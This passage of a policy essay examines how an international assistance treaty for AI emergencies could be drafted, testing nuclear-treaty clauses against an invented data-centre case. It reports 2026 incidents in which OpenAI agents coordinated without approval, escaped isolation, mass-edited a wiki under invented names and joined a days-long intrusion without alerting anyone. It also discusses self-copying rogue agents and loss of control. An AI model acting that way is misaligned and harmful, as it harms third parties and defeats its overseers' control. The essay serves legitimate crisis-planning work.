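
*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a different kind of register, the Scenario Response Registry, which would complement this one. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run drills. It might find, for example, that three organisations all expected a fourth to disconnect the machines, but the fourth had no plan to do so.

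Under the proposal, an organisation could have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. This penalty might work for companies, which a regulator can compel to take part. Applying it to states would be risky because they might stay away, as most did from the IAEA's first response network. Mengesha would also restrict access to the filed plans. That seems wise for a register of teams too, since an attacker could use a public list to see which countries have nobody to call.

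### Rapid-response teams and ready-made agreements

Chatham House has made the proposal closest to the nuclear system. It recommends teams of technical experts that could work across borders during an AI crisis. They would advise governments and take part in the response, helping to diagnose the threat and keep it from getting worse. Chatham House considers the international network of AI security institutes the best host for these teams, because its members already test models together and have agreements with AI companies. A new international organisation might be possible later.

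Chatham House argues that governments in a crisis rarely create new institutions and instead expand the ones they have. The 1986 nuclear treaties fit this pattern. But the institutes' network would have to change considerably to handle emergencies. Its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests research more than emergency response. Chatham House accepts that governments would need to widen the network's mandate and that the institutes would need secure funding and political backing.

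Chatham House thinks it is most feasible to start with allied countries that already trust each other and share intelligence, for instance through the EU, the G7 or the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. Trust saves time when a team needs access to sensitive networks, but a country outside these groups would be as badly off in an AI emergency as it is now in a cyberattack. The report partly addresses this by recommending regional crisis hubs and shared forensic and monitoring facilities for countries with less capacity, but it doesn't oblige anyone to respond when such a country asks for help.

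Chatham House also wants governments to draft agreements before they are needed. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration and was fully drafted years before governments were willing to adopt it. For AI, governments would settle the main obligations and wording beforehand, along with separate modules they could select to suit the crisis. Drafting would let them make progress while postponing the hardest questions, including who pays and how much sovereignty states give up.

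The 1984 guidelines served this purpose for the Assistance Convention, which still came into force only ten months after Chernobyl. An unsigned draft mostly helps with later emergencies, so governments need at least some terms in force before an emergency begins. Otherwise, a requesting state and its helpers would have to spend the first day settling the questions that the draft postponed. As a partial remedy, Chatham House suggests that existing international organisations write their own crisis procedures, which they could activate without waiting for a new agreement among states.

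### Deciding when an incident is international

Gomez and colleagues address an earlier step, deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Their paper sets out eight criteria for this and assesses the law as it stood in April 2026. The first two criteria filter out incidents that AI didn't help cause or that fall outside the rules, such as military ones where a jurisdiction excludes them. Under the third, three kinds of incident go straight to international coordination even if nobody has been hurt yet: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and a developer's loss of control over a model. The remaining criteria cover patterns of related incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses.

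The three possible results are "escalate", "alert" and "discard". When the researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

The paper's most useful idea for an assistance agreement is to escalate before there is harm. Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, companies mostly don't have to report an incident until it has caused harm. SB 53 counts the loss of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to contain the model. Gomez and colleagues add that the developer is often the only one who can see the danger early and has the least reason to report it. They argue that reporting should therefore be mandatory, and this is a good argument because a government can't ask for help with a problem that only a foreign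 company knows about.

The first criterion could be too strict if governments used it to decide who gets assistance. One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Discarding it may be right for an international alarm, but a government that wanted help finding out whether AI was involved would need a lower threshold.

The framework doesn't organise assistance. An "alert" can mean that a country needs support because it lacks capacity, but the paper doesn't specify who should provide that support or whether the country has to request it.

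### A United Nations plan

Truby wants governments to agree on a common definition, a severity scale, a system for exchanging reports and a global coordinator. Every country would name a 24-hour contact point for AI emergencies. The plan would also list measures such as slowing down risky AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control. It would use radio and other methods of communication that still work if people can no longer trust what they see online. The plan doesn't require a new agency, because the parts it needs already exist in rules on disease, nuclear accidents, telecommunications and cybercrime. Truby draws on disaster-law research on how to combine them.

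The UN would oversee the plan. Truby argues that an AI emergency won't be confined to one alliance, and that a UN system would give technical help to countries without advanced AI capacity, so that a few major powers wouldn't carry the whole burden. This is the main disagreement with Chatham House, which would begin with allies. The UN version is plainly more attractive to a country like the one with the data centre. But it would still need experts, and the governments with the best teams may not want a UN coordinator to have any say over them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is also not a UN member.

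Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang (2026), told a meeting in India that diplomats think in years while AI crises unfold in milliseconds. No team could respond that quickly, so automatic safeguards have to cover the first moments, and governments need to agree in advance on the rules for everything after that.

Truby's op-ed *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* calls for a UN-backed framework with warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised communication channel. A single channel would prevent contradictory orders, but it would also be a single point of failure, as the IAEA found when it couldn't reach Iran's regulator.

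### China's plans and international proposals

China has done more than most countries to include AI in its emergency planning. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI among the risks that officials should prepare for. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) traces China's regulatory measures to rules from August 2023, which require providers of certain public-facing AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Registration could save time in an emergency, because officials would already know which company was responsible for a model. These arrangements are domestic, though, and don't offer help to other states.

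In July 2026, the chair's statement from a meeting on AI governance in Shanghai called for emergency response systems and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". That month, 29 countries signed an agreement there to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its stated purposes are broad, and it is too early to tell whether it will do any emergency work.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the most specific recent proposal from a Chinese-led project. Researchers in Beijing wrote it with contributions from Chinese and foreign companies and universities. It suggests specialist contact points in each country, joint exercises, criteria for escalating an incident, and deadlines for responding. It also recommends dividing responsibilities according to who actually controls a model and can respond, which would give companies a large share.

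The same report assessed how well 24 countries had prepared, using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting risks, but only around 40% had such arrangements for responding to incidents and recovering afterwards. Only seven countries had them for exchanging risk information and holding exercises across borders. Thirteen of the countries were high-income and only three were lower-middle or low-income, so the figures for the whole world are probably worse. The figures also measure published arrangements, which may not work in practice.

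Other proposals discuss emergencies more briefly. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the US government could detect and prepare for urgent threats from AI, including loss of control. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* describes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. Under the compact, states would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and "collective response mechanisms".

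### Which proposals include help on request

| Proposal | What it mainly provides | Help for a state that asks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatham House | Response teams, ready-made agreements, shared facilities | Yes, in outline, starting with allies |
| Truby | A UN plan with contact points and a coordinator | Technical help in principle, with no procedure for requests |
| World Internet Conference | Contact points, deadlines, joint exercises | Joint response, but no clear commitment to send or lend experts |
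| Gomez and colleagues | Criteria for an international alert | Recognises the need but doesn't supply the help |
| Mengesha | Response plans filed in advance | Only if a plan happens to include it |
| Gruetzemacher | Measures for containment, neutralisation and recovery | None |
| China's domestic plans | National preparation and registration of models | None |

Only Chatham House's proposal comes close to a working assistance system, and it has no equivalent of the nuclear treaty's duty to answer a request for assistance. Gomez and colleagues go little further than notification. Their criteria are for deciding who should be told about an incident and how urgently.

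Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and geopolitics. The framework calls international coordination essential for AI systems spread over several countries and acknowledges that the alternative is to violate other states' sovereignty, but it doesn't explain how governments would coordinate. This is a large omission because several of the framework's stronger measures, such as shutting down networks in many countries at once, would need the consent of governments that might not agree there was an emergency.

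### Two incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents caused two incidents that give some idea of whether a request system would have helped. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares them using published investigations. In both, OpenAI was running many agents on separate tasks with no approved way to coordinate, but the agents began working together.

In the first, starting in May, agents doing web research made about 17,000 edits to a German-language programming wiki that people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. The agents used more than 3,700 invented names. The second happened while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in a days-long intrusion into a third party.

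On the wiki, a moderator saw the edits and began deleting pages. Only a handful of the agents considered alerting a person to the intrusion, and none did. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later reconstructed what had happened.

OpenAI was responsible for the agents in both cases and could end their runs. The groups dissolved when the runs ended. Neither incident would therefore count as a loss of control under Gruetzemacher's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The intrusion might well have triggered an immediate international alert under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues. That depends on whether a developer has lost control when it can stop its agents but doesn't know what they are doing.

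A treaty like the Assistance Convention would have done little to help the wiki. Its moderator couldn't have made a request on a government's behalf, and few ministries would have treated strange edits on an old website as an emergency. Some accounts had names like "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen those names, so the moderator needed a contact who could ask the AI companies whether the agents were theirs. An AI security institute could offer that service to the public without a treaty, and the service might also give early warning of something more serious.

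In the intrusion, the victim would have needed to know what the agents had reached and whether any access remained. OpenAI had the best records. If the victim was in another country, its government could have asked American officials to obtain those records and lend analysts to interpret them. But the victim or its government had to know about the incident first, so a duty on OpenAI to notify them quickly would have been more useful at the start than a right to request a team.

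The investigations also show how far outside experts depend on the company. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to publish only thirty word-for-word extracts of the agents' reasoning and required them to paraphrase the rest. METR and Redwood also warned that their automated tools may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. In the wiki case, investigators couldn't establish whether the agents' tasks were part of training or testing. A government that relied on borrowed experts would want to agree on fuller access, though it could accept limits on what the experts published.

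Both incidents were easier to handle because a known company was running the agents and could turn them off. An assistance system would have mattered much more if copies had kept running in a foreign data centre after OpenAI ended its own runs, or if an unknown person had been running an open-weight model. The company might then have been unable to shut the agents down, and the government with legal power over the machines would have needed someone else to tell it which ones to disconnect.

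## The terms an AI assistance agreement would need

No current AI proposal includes a full set of assistance terms, but drafters could start from the Assistance Convention. Some of its clauses would work for AI unchanged, while others would fail immediately. Applying them to one emergency from start to finish helps show which.

This invented case adds detail to the earlier example of a small country with a foreign-owned data centre. The country has 1.5 million people and no AI security institute. A foreign cloud company owns the data centre, which has 9,000 servers and 1,100 business customers, 800 of them abroad. The country's 14 public hospitals keep their records there, and a neighbouring country's ambulance service runs its dispatch system there. At six on a Monday morning, the neighbour's government calls to say that something in the data centre has been breaking into banks since midnight,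 much faster than human hackers could. The cloud company finds that one customer, who signed up with a stolen identity, is renting 300 servers, but it doesn't know what is running on them.

### Is it an emergency?

The Assistance Convention doesn't define the emergencies it covers. This has caused little trouble, because states can usually confirm a nuclear emergency with a radiation meter. An AI agreement needs a definition, since otherwise a state asked for help with AI attacks could reply that they were ordinary cybercrime.

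An agreement could start with the definition of loss of control used by the UN Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an autonomous AI system if they can't reliably direct, constrain or stop it. The panel was assessing how AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its definition suits a request for help better than Gruetzemacher's, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, because a government can't know that in the first hour.

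Even the panel's definition would be hard to apply early in an emergency, when it may be unclear whether a person is directing the attacks. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. The agreement should therefore accept reasonable suspicion. It could cover any case where a state has grounds to suspect that an AI system is causing serious harm, or is about to, and can't confirm or stop it alone.

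Gomez and colleagues list three conditions that together justify raising an international alarm before anyone is hurt: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. The invented case clearly meets the last condition, because the banks see only the break-ins and the cloud company sees only rented servers. To request assistance, a government shouldn't have to prove that severe harm is likely, because a false alarm would take up a few hours of analysts' time.

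The agreement should not define an emergency by a numerical threshold. California's SB 53 uses figures such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and a country that waited for either would ask for help far too late. The definition should still exclude slow, continuous harms, such as the effect of chatbots on their users' mental health. These harms are real, but they need regulation rather than emergency assistance, because they have no clear start or end and a response team could never finish its work.

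### Who may ask

At eight o'clock the government sends a request. Article 2 of the nuclear treaty could apply here almost as written. The country can ask other states directly or through a coordinator, and it doesn't have to know what kind of help it needs.

The Tampere Convention, a 1998 treaty on emergency telecommunications after disasters, adds two requirements worth copying. A state that asks another state directly for help must tell the coordinator as soon as possible. In an AI emergency, the coordinator would then notice if three countries were asking for the same experts. The requesting state must also list the immunities and regulatory waivers it has put in place, so lawyers in the assisting state could start checking the terms while its analysts prepare.

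The cloud company might prefer to call in foreign experts itself, and it is free to hire a private firm, but it shouldn't be able to request help under the treaty. It can't grant immunity or decide which hospital loses its records, and the government might end up hosting a foreign team it never invited. The *Tampere Convention* also bars companies from making requests, though it lets states ask them for help and lets them provide it if the laws that apply to them allow.

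The nuclear treaty has no rule for companies that discover an emergency before the government does. An AI agreement should have each state require companies on its territory to report a suspected emergency to the government at once. A company could then propose that the government request assistance, and the government would have to decide within an hour or two.

The government also needs powers over the company. Chatham House recommends that states prepare contingency powers that take effect when specified triggers are met. These would include powers to demand data quickly and to restrict operations temporarily, subject to judicial limits. Without such powers, a government could invite experts into the country but be unable to get them the customer records.

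### How fast offers must come

An AI assistance agreement would need to replace "promptly" with a deadline in hours. In the IAEA's sample plan, the field team arrives five days after the request, and the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve allows 48 hours for the reply alone. In the invented case, though, the system spreads to 40 more servers before the end of the first afternoon.

Three deadlines would probably be realistic: an acknowledgement within 30 minutes, an expert on the telephone within two hours, and a firm offer or refusal within six. Advice by telephone commits the assisting state to very little, so governments could accept a short deadline for it, but people who have to travel need longer.

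The coordinator should also ask several states at once. Suppose each of four states independently has a 60% chance of having analysts free. If the coordinator asks all four together, there is a 97% chance that at least one will say yes. If it asks them one at a time and each takes the full six hours to answer, there is a 16% chance that the country will still be waiting after 12 hours. The odds would be much worse if a fault in a popular model had affected 20 countries at once.

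In the invented case, two states agree to help. Six analysts from one country's AI security institute are on the line by ten o'clock.

### Who orders the shutdown

By 3 p.m., the analysts have found AI agents on 340 servers, including 40 that the suspicious customer never rented. The agents run on a stolen copy of an American company's closed model. The team's leader advises disconnecting the whole building from the internet within 20 minutes, before the agents can copy themselves elsewhere. The health minister wants four hours so that hospitals can print patients' medication lists and switch to paper, and nobody has told the neighbour's ambulance service anything.

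Article 3 gives the decision to the host, and that still seems right. But the host needs its helpers less than in a radiation emergency, where the local authorities couldn't recover the source themselves. Here, a security guard can shut the system down by pulling out a cable. The helpers can't prevent a rash shutdown by refusing to take part, or force a late one to happen sooner, so their influence depends on their advice.

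What the nuclear treaty lacks is a way to reach this decision in minutes. Three additions would help:

- The team's leader would put the advice in writing, with the likely result of acting now, in one hour and in four hours, and how sure the team is of each.
- The host would name in advance one official who can order a disconnection, and keep a list of the services in each large data centre on which lives depend.
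- If nobody could reach that official within an agreed time, the team could take steps that are easy to reverse, such as isolating a server, but couldn't erase anything or cut the power.

The list of services would matter most on the day of an emergency. It would let the engineers block all traffic except connections to the 14 hospitals and the ambulance service. The minister and the team's leader agree to this, though the leader warns that the agents might escape through the connections that stay open. The engineers start blocking traffic at four o'clock.

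Because the machines serve the 800 foreign customers, other countries could suffer from the host's attempt to stop the emergency as well as from the emergency itself. The 1986 drafters didn't face this problem with nuclear accidents. The agreement should require the host to warn states whose essential services depend on the machines, if there is time, but it shouldn't give them a veto. With customers in dozens of countries, a veto could let one hesitant government keep a dangerous system running.

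### Permission to work on the machines

The analysts work from another country, and computer-crime laws generally punish anyone who enters a computer without permission. Under Article 8, the host gives immunity to helpers whose names it has accepted. The wording doesn't require them to be in the host country, so remote analysts could probably rely on it, but a prosecutor in their own country could still bring a case.

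Clear permission would protect the analysts better than immunity. The host government can let them into its own computers, but the servers belong to the cloud company and much of the data belongs to its customers. The host government therefore needs the power under domestic law to issue a written authorisation that names the servers, the permitted actions and when permission ends. The other parties would agree to treat work within those limits as lawful under their own computer-crime laws.

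Accepting each helper by name also takes too long when analysts work in shifts. The host could instead accept an institute's staff list in advance and remove anyone it distrusts.

Companies also need some protection, since a customer might sue the American developer for helping. Unlike Article 8 of the nuclear treaty, the *Tampere Convention* extends immunity to organisations as well as people. But this immunity applies only as far as the host's national law permits, and the host need not grant it to organisations based in its own territory. An AI agreement should copy the wider coverage without making immunity depend on the host's national law.

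### Secrets on both sides

Article 6, which covers confidentiality, would need the most rewriting. The team in the data centre could read medical records, ministry files and the business data of a thousand companies. The 340 servers also hold the stolen model's weights, so anyone who copies the disks as evidence may also get a working copy of a valuable American model.

Each side therefore has reason to distrust the other. The host may suspect that the helpers will read its files for their intelligence service or leave a backdoor in the network. The assisting state and the American company may suspect that the host will keep the weights or the analysts' tools.

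Rules on access can reduce both risks. Besides having local staff watch and record the analysts' commands, as in a cyberattack, the host could ask a second assisting state to review the work. The analysts could examine the weights on machines inside the building, and if they needed a copy as evidence, they could encrypt it and split the key so that neither government could open it alone. When the work was done, both sides would watch the deletion. They would keep only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that lets others recognise an identical copy but not run it. (Changing the file even slightly changes the code, so the fingerprint wouldn't catch an altered copy.)

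Limiting access at the start is worth more than a promise to delete files later, because nobody can prove that a government has kept no copy, but the promise is still worth having. The *Tampere Convention* forbids a requesting state from using borrowed telecommunications resources for purposes not directly related to disasters. An AI agreement could similarly forbid the host state from using borrowed tools, passwords or model weights for anything but the emergency.

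The helpers also need permission to warn others, which Article 6 arguably denies them. They should be free to send every party the technical signs of the attack straight away, as long as they leave out customers' names and state data.

### Licences and export controls

The American developer wants to help. Its engineers know how the model behaves and what traces it leaves, but export controls, which restrict passing sensitive technology to foreigners, may require the company to get a licence from its own government before sending that information abroad. The nuclear treaty has no clause on licences required by the assisting country.

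Events in June 2026 suggest how serious this gap could be. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

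The legal basis was doubtful. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of the law unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that in May 2025 the government had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. These doubts would not help a country in an emergency, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a court would have needed much longer to decide whether it had to.

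The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Analysts who relied on one of those models to search logs would have lost access to it mid-mission.

The reason for the order is also in dispute. The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, mentions another claim, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If that is right, a company would take a considerable risk by giving a foreign response team access to a model without first asking the government.

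Even close allies have had trouble agreeing on access to AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. By 11 October, it had dropped its request that the companies withhold unreleased models from the institute, according to a newspaper report carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The US still has not published its framework for reviewing advanced models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments as one of the unknowns.

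The *Tampere Convention* was meant to solve a similar problem. Import rules often kept relief workers from bringing radios and satellite telephones into disaster areas, according to ITU's summary of the treaty, also titled *Tampere Convention*. Under Article 9, states must reduce or remove such barriers. The article's suggestions include exemptions, advance clearance, faster reviews, recognition of another country's approvals and temporary waivers. Each state reports what it has done, and the coordinator keeps a public list.

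The Tampere Convention requires states to lower these barriers only "when possible" and in line with their national law, and another paragraph leaves their export controls intact. ITU's guide for governments, *How to become a party or be bound by the Tampere Convention* (2025), goes further than the treaty's wording by describing the barriers as waived. The treaty is therefore a good model for import rules and visas, but it doesn't remove export controls, the obstacle that matters most for AI.

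An AI agreement would have to go further. Each state with major AI companies could issue a standing licence that allowed named institutes to receive account records, technical advice and detection tools during an emergency. The licence would not cover model weights, since no government is likely to approve their export in advance. The United States has already done something similar on a small scale. Tech Policy Press reported that, about two weeks after the June order, the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. Emergency responders could be exempted in the same way, provided the list of them existed before the emergency.

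### Who bears the losses

Most customers are offline for 30 hours. If each loses €10,000 on average, they lose €11 million in total, including €8 million lost by customers abroad. One of the analysts also deletes the only copy of a local accounting firm's files, which costs the firm €400,000.

| Loss | Amount | Does Article 10 protect the helpers? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost business inside the country | €3 million | Doubtful, because lost income may not count as damage to property |
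| Lost business abroad | €8 million | No, because it occurs outside the host's territory |
| The accounting firm's files | €400,000 | Only if the host treats data as property |

Article 10 covers death, injury, damage to property and damage to the environment, which are the harms a radiation accident causes. A shutdown mostly costs people money, so an AI agreement would have to mention financial loss and lost data explicitly.

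Customers would have a better claim against the host or the cloud company than against the helpers, since the host ordered the shutdown. But a foreign customer might still sue the analysts' institute or the American developer in its own country's courts. Making the host pay every such claim, as the nuclear treaty does for damage on the host's own territory, could ruin it, because the €11 million in this example could easily be €1 billion with a bigger data centre.

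It would be better for each party to bar claims in its own courts against helpers who stayed within the host's authorisation, except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing. This would cost governments little and remove most of the risk to helpers. The drawback is that some customers would get no compensation, or only what their insurance or their contract with the cloud company paid. The host could still compensate people the helpers harmed on its territory, up to a fixed limit, and a fund paid for by richer states could cover the rest.

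### Who pays the team

The team consists of six analysts who work remotely for five days and two engineers who spend ten days in the country. At €1,500 a day, those 50 days of work cost €75,000. That is less than 1% of the customers' losses, so a dispute over the bill shouldn't delay the work.

Article 7 allows free help but doesn't make it the default. Under the *Tampere Convention*, a state receiving help owes nothing unless it agreed to the terms beforehand. The convention also lets helpers refer to published rates and has the coordinator prepare a model payment agreement. In an AI emergency, the first 72 hours of help could be free, with published rates after that. The same terms could apply to companies that had accepted them in advance, as the *Tampere Convention* provides.

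### Copies in other countries

On Tuesday, the analysts discover that the agents copied themselves to machines in four other countries before the engineers blocked the traffic. Two of the countries belong to the agreement, one doesn't, and one has no diplomatic relations with the host. An analyst has found the password for one of the machines, but the host's authorisation doesn't apply there.

The nuclear treaty lets each affected state request help for itself but doesn't require anyone to coordinate the states' responses. An AI agreement should have the coordinator send the machines' addresses and the model's fingerprint to every government concerned, whether or not it is a party. Each party would have to reply within a few hours that it had disconnected the machines on its territory, needed help or refused to act. The states should disconnect the machines at the same time, if possible,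 because an agent that noticed others disappearing might move to other machines.

Getting every country to act in time becomes much harder as the number of countries grows. If each has an independent 90% chance of acting in time, the chance that all four succeed is 66%. With 20 countries, it is 12%. Saving a few hours in the first country could therefore help more than extensive coordination later.

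The case would also be harder if the agents used an open-weight model, because thousands of people might be using the same model lawfully and responders would have to find the harmful agents among them. Every copy of the stolen model, by contrast, is illegal, so a government can delete any copy it finds.

### Ending the mission

Article 11 lets either side ask to end the operation, and this rule would work as written in an AI agreement. The *Tampere Convention* also requires both sides to consider the effect on human life, which would matter if a team wanted to leave before the hospitals were safely back online.

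The nuclear treaty has no test for when the job is finished. An AI agreement would need one, because AI agents may have left a copy of themselves that nobody has found, while a radioactive source in a shielded container is visibly under control. The agreement could require that, before assistance ends, essential services are running, a second team has checked the network, and no known copy has been active for 14 days. The host would then cancel every password the helpers had used. The other parties should receive the final report, without the customers' data, even if the host would rather keep it private, because they may be running the same model.

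### The remaining clauses

The invented case doesn't test every part of the Assistance Convention. The other main provisions would need fewer changes:

| 1986 provision | For AI |
|---|---|
| Side agreements between states (Article 1) | Works as written |
| Medical treatment or temporary relocation of people abroad (Article 2.5) | Needs changing, so that a state can also move hospital records and other essential services to another state's servers |
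| Contact points available at all hours (Article 4) | Works, with a backup that doesn't use the internet |
| Help with plans, laws and training (Article 5) | Works as written |
| Transit through other countries (Article 9) | Needs changing to keep the helpers' network connections open as well as let people through |
| Disputes after a year of talks (Article 13) | Works for arguments over money, but is useless during an emergency |
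| Provisional application (Article 15) | Works, and is valuable because ratification is slow |

Governments adopted the Tampere Convention in June 1998, but it needed 30 ratifications and didn't come into force until January 2005.

### Where the agreement could be based

In 1986, the nuclear states had the IAEA, which had technical staff and included both the Soviet Union and the United States as members. AI has no equivalent body, and each organization that could take on the role lacks something it would need.

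A UN body would be open to the most countries. The UN already has some experience with such a treaty, since the *Tampere Convention* relies on its Emergency Relief Coordinator, with technical support from the ITU. Chatham House suggests that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. The Security Council has also shown interest, hearing from the heads of AI companies about loss of control in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

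Chatham House also warns that talks among many governments move too slowly to help in an emergency. That is a good reason not to let a committee direct the response, but a UN office could pass on requests for help without a vote, as the IAEA's emergency centre routinely does. The office's more serious weakness is that it would have few people able to diagnose an AI system.

The network of AI security institutes has those people. But China was not a founding member, and the dispute over Britain's testing suggests that a government can restrict an institute's access at short notice.

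A regional group is easier to trust and may have its own money, as the EU does. It could also set a common form of authorisation for its members to work on each other's networks. But some regions have no leading AI company and few experts, and their members may all need help at once.

Bilateral agreements are the quickest to conclude. They are also the most direct way to deal with export licences, because the state that issues the licences would be a party. The small country would want one with the United States and another with China, but it has little to offer either in return.

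The best arrangement is probably a combination. A small UN office could keep the contact list and pass on requests at any hour. The institutes' network could test the teams and maintain the register, and bilateral agreements could cover licences and company records. Handovers between them would take time, so the country needing help should be able to call an institute directly and inform the UN office afterwards. If governments could set up only one part at first, the UN office would be the cheapest and would do the most for countries without allies, though it could do little until some states had promised to respond to the requests it passed on.

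### Objections and replies

Assistance that a state has to request will arrive too late for the first minutes of an AI emergency, which only automatic safeguards can cover. An AI agent can copy itself in minutes, and the invented government didn't get advice until four hours after the first warning. But emergencies usually last longer than that. The OpenAI agents' intrusion in 2026 lasted for days, and Costa Rica was still restoring its systems after six weeks. Help that arrives on the first afternoon can still limit the spread and get hospitals working again.

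Another complaint is that the help would be voluntary, so the states with the best experts could keep them at home. In the nuclear case, twelve RANET members offered equipment to Ukraine, which is fairly reassuring about emergencies in one country but less so about an emergency that also hits the experts' own countries. Requiring states to send a team would probably deter them from joining, but requiring a few hours of advice by telephone might not. Governments could also pay private firms in advance, as the EU does.

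However it is drafted, an assistance agreement is also useless if the host doesn't want help. But other states have more options than they would after a nuclear accident, because they can block traffic from a data centre, whereas they can't stop fallout at the border. AI companies can also close the accounts of customers there. These measures might contain a system that hadn't yet spread. They would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that use the data centre, which gives a hesitant government a reason to ask for help before that happens. Keeping requests confidential for the first few days might persuade a government that mainly fears embarrassment.

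Dependence on rival powers is the hardest objection to answer. The American or Chinese government could withhold its experts, refuse a licence or demand something in return. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the June order's message as a warning not to build on American AI. A country whose data centre ran a Chinese model on an American company's servers might need both governments to cooperate at the same time.

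Rivals have cooperated in emergencies before, as when American and Soviet experts both helped Brazil in 1987, during the Cold War. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, has called for crisis hotlines on AI with China. This is one official's proposal, and a hotline between large powers wouldn't give a small country any right to use it.

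The small country can reduce the risk by making agreements with several states and by using open-weight models for its most important public services. Using open-weight models wouldn't help if the dangerous system ran on someone else's closed model, as it does in the invented case.
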